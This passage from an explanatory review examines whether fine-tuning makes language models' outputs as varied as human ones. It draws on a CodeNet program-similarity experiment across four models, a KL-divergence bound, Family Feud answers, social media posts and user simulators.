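In their third experiment, Skobelev and colleagues fine-tuned the same four models on Python programs from CodeNet, a collection of solutions to programming contest problems. The contest sites had accepted these programs as correct. Each model then wrote 32 programs for each of 2,647 problems.

Two programs can do the same thing with different variable names, so the researchers compared structure. A tool turns each program into a tree of its operations, leaving out comments and replacing names with standard labels. The similarity of two programs is

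1 − d / (n₁ + n₂),

where d is the number of changes needed to turn one tree into the other, and n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the trees. In one problem, a program must print A + B if A divides B, and B − A otherwise. Two accepted solutions had trees of 34 parts each and differed by two changes, so their similarity was 1 − 2/68, or 0.97.

The table gives the median collision ratio on problems that the researchers could score both before and after fine-tuning. It also shows how many of the generated programs were valid Python.

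| | R before | R after | Valid before | Valid after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 1.035 | 0.971 | 94.8% | 91.3% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.740 | 0.915 | 43.1% | 67.4% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.844 | 1.003 | 13.5% | 89.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 1.637 | 0.974 | 99.0% | 91.5% |

The Qwen models started out too diverse and the Gemma models too uniform, and fine-tuning moved all four closer to the human level. Gemma 2 improved only slightly, from 3.5% above the human level to 2.9% below it. The other three are clearer evidence that the same kind of training can correct errors in opposite directions.

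The Qwen models' excess variety may come partly from incorrect programs. The human programs had all solved their problems, while the generated ones only had to be valid Python. Shypula and colleagues showed that failed programs can make a model look more diverse, and some of the Qwen models' valid programs may have been wrong in many different ways. Qwen3.5-4B also writes out its reasoning by default, and each output could have at most 1,024 tokens. This may explain why so few of its first attempts were valid, and it makes the comparison between models uneven.

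The theorem says almost nothing about these programs because they are too long. The KL divergence of a whole text is the sum of the divergences at each token, so the bound becomes

gap ≤ √(number of tokens × average divergence per token).

A collision gap cannot exceed 1, so the bound is useful only if the total divergence is below 1. For a text of 50 tokens, the divergence must average below 0.02 nats per token, which puts perplexity within about 2% of the lowest possible. For 500 tokens, perplexity must be within about 0.2%. Skobelev and colleagues did not measure this divergence for CodeNet, so the bound cannot explain the improvement seen there in experiments.

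### From fixed answers to open dialogue

A survey answer is a single letter, so it can't contain unnatural wording, and the researchers considered only the probabilities of the listed options. Programs are longer, but the comparison ignored names and comments, where much of a programmer's personal style appears. Nobody judged whether the output seemed human in either experiment.

Jo's second test suggests that open-ended answers are harder to match. He used *Family Feud*, a game show in which contestants guess how 100 people answered questions such as "Besides books, name something people read." On new questions, fine-tuning reduced the average total variation distance from 0.74 to only 0.67. The share of questions for which the model produced none of the human answers fell from about 30% to 20%. These results are not directly comparable with those for the opinion questions, because Jo used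 a different measure and trained on fewer questions (about 870 rather than 1,050). The fine-tuned model also lost some creative ability on other tasks.

Social media posts are even more open-ended. *AI-generated language remains systematically distinguishable from human communication* compares nine open-weight models with real users on three platforms. Even after calibration and selection among several drafts, the best models' posts could still be distinguished from human ones.

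Results from user simulators are mixed. UserLM-8b's opening messages were about as varied as real ones, but Zhu and colleagues' mental health simulator lost lexical diversity with more training data while its MAUVE score rose slightly. The theorem allows this because MAUVE is not a KL divergence, and the divergence over a whole session could be far above 1 even if the model predicts each word fairly well. A simulator's later messages also depend on its earlier ones, so a small early mistake can lead it away from anything a real user would do.

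Surveys and programming contests collect many people's answers to the same prompt, but recorded conversations usually don't. To repeat the test for dialogue, researchers could show the same unfinished conversation to 30 people, collect each person's next message, and compare the variety of those messages with that of a simulator's messages before and after fine-tuning. If judges also rated each message for realism, researchers could see whether the simulator's ratings rise or fall as its diversity approaches the human level.
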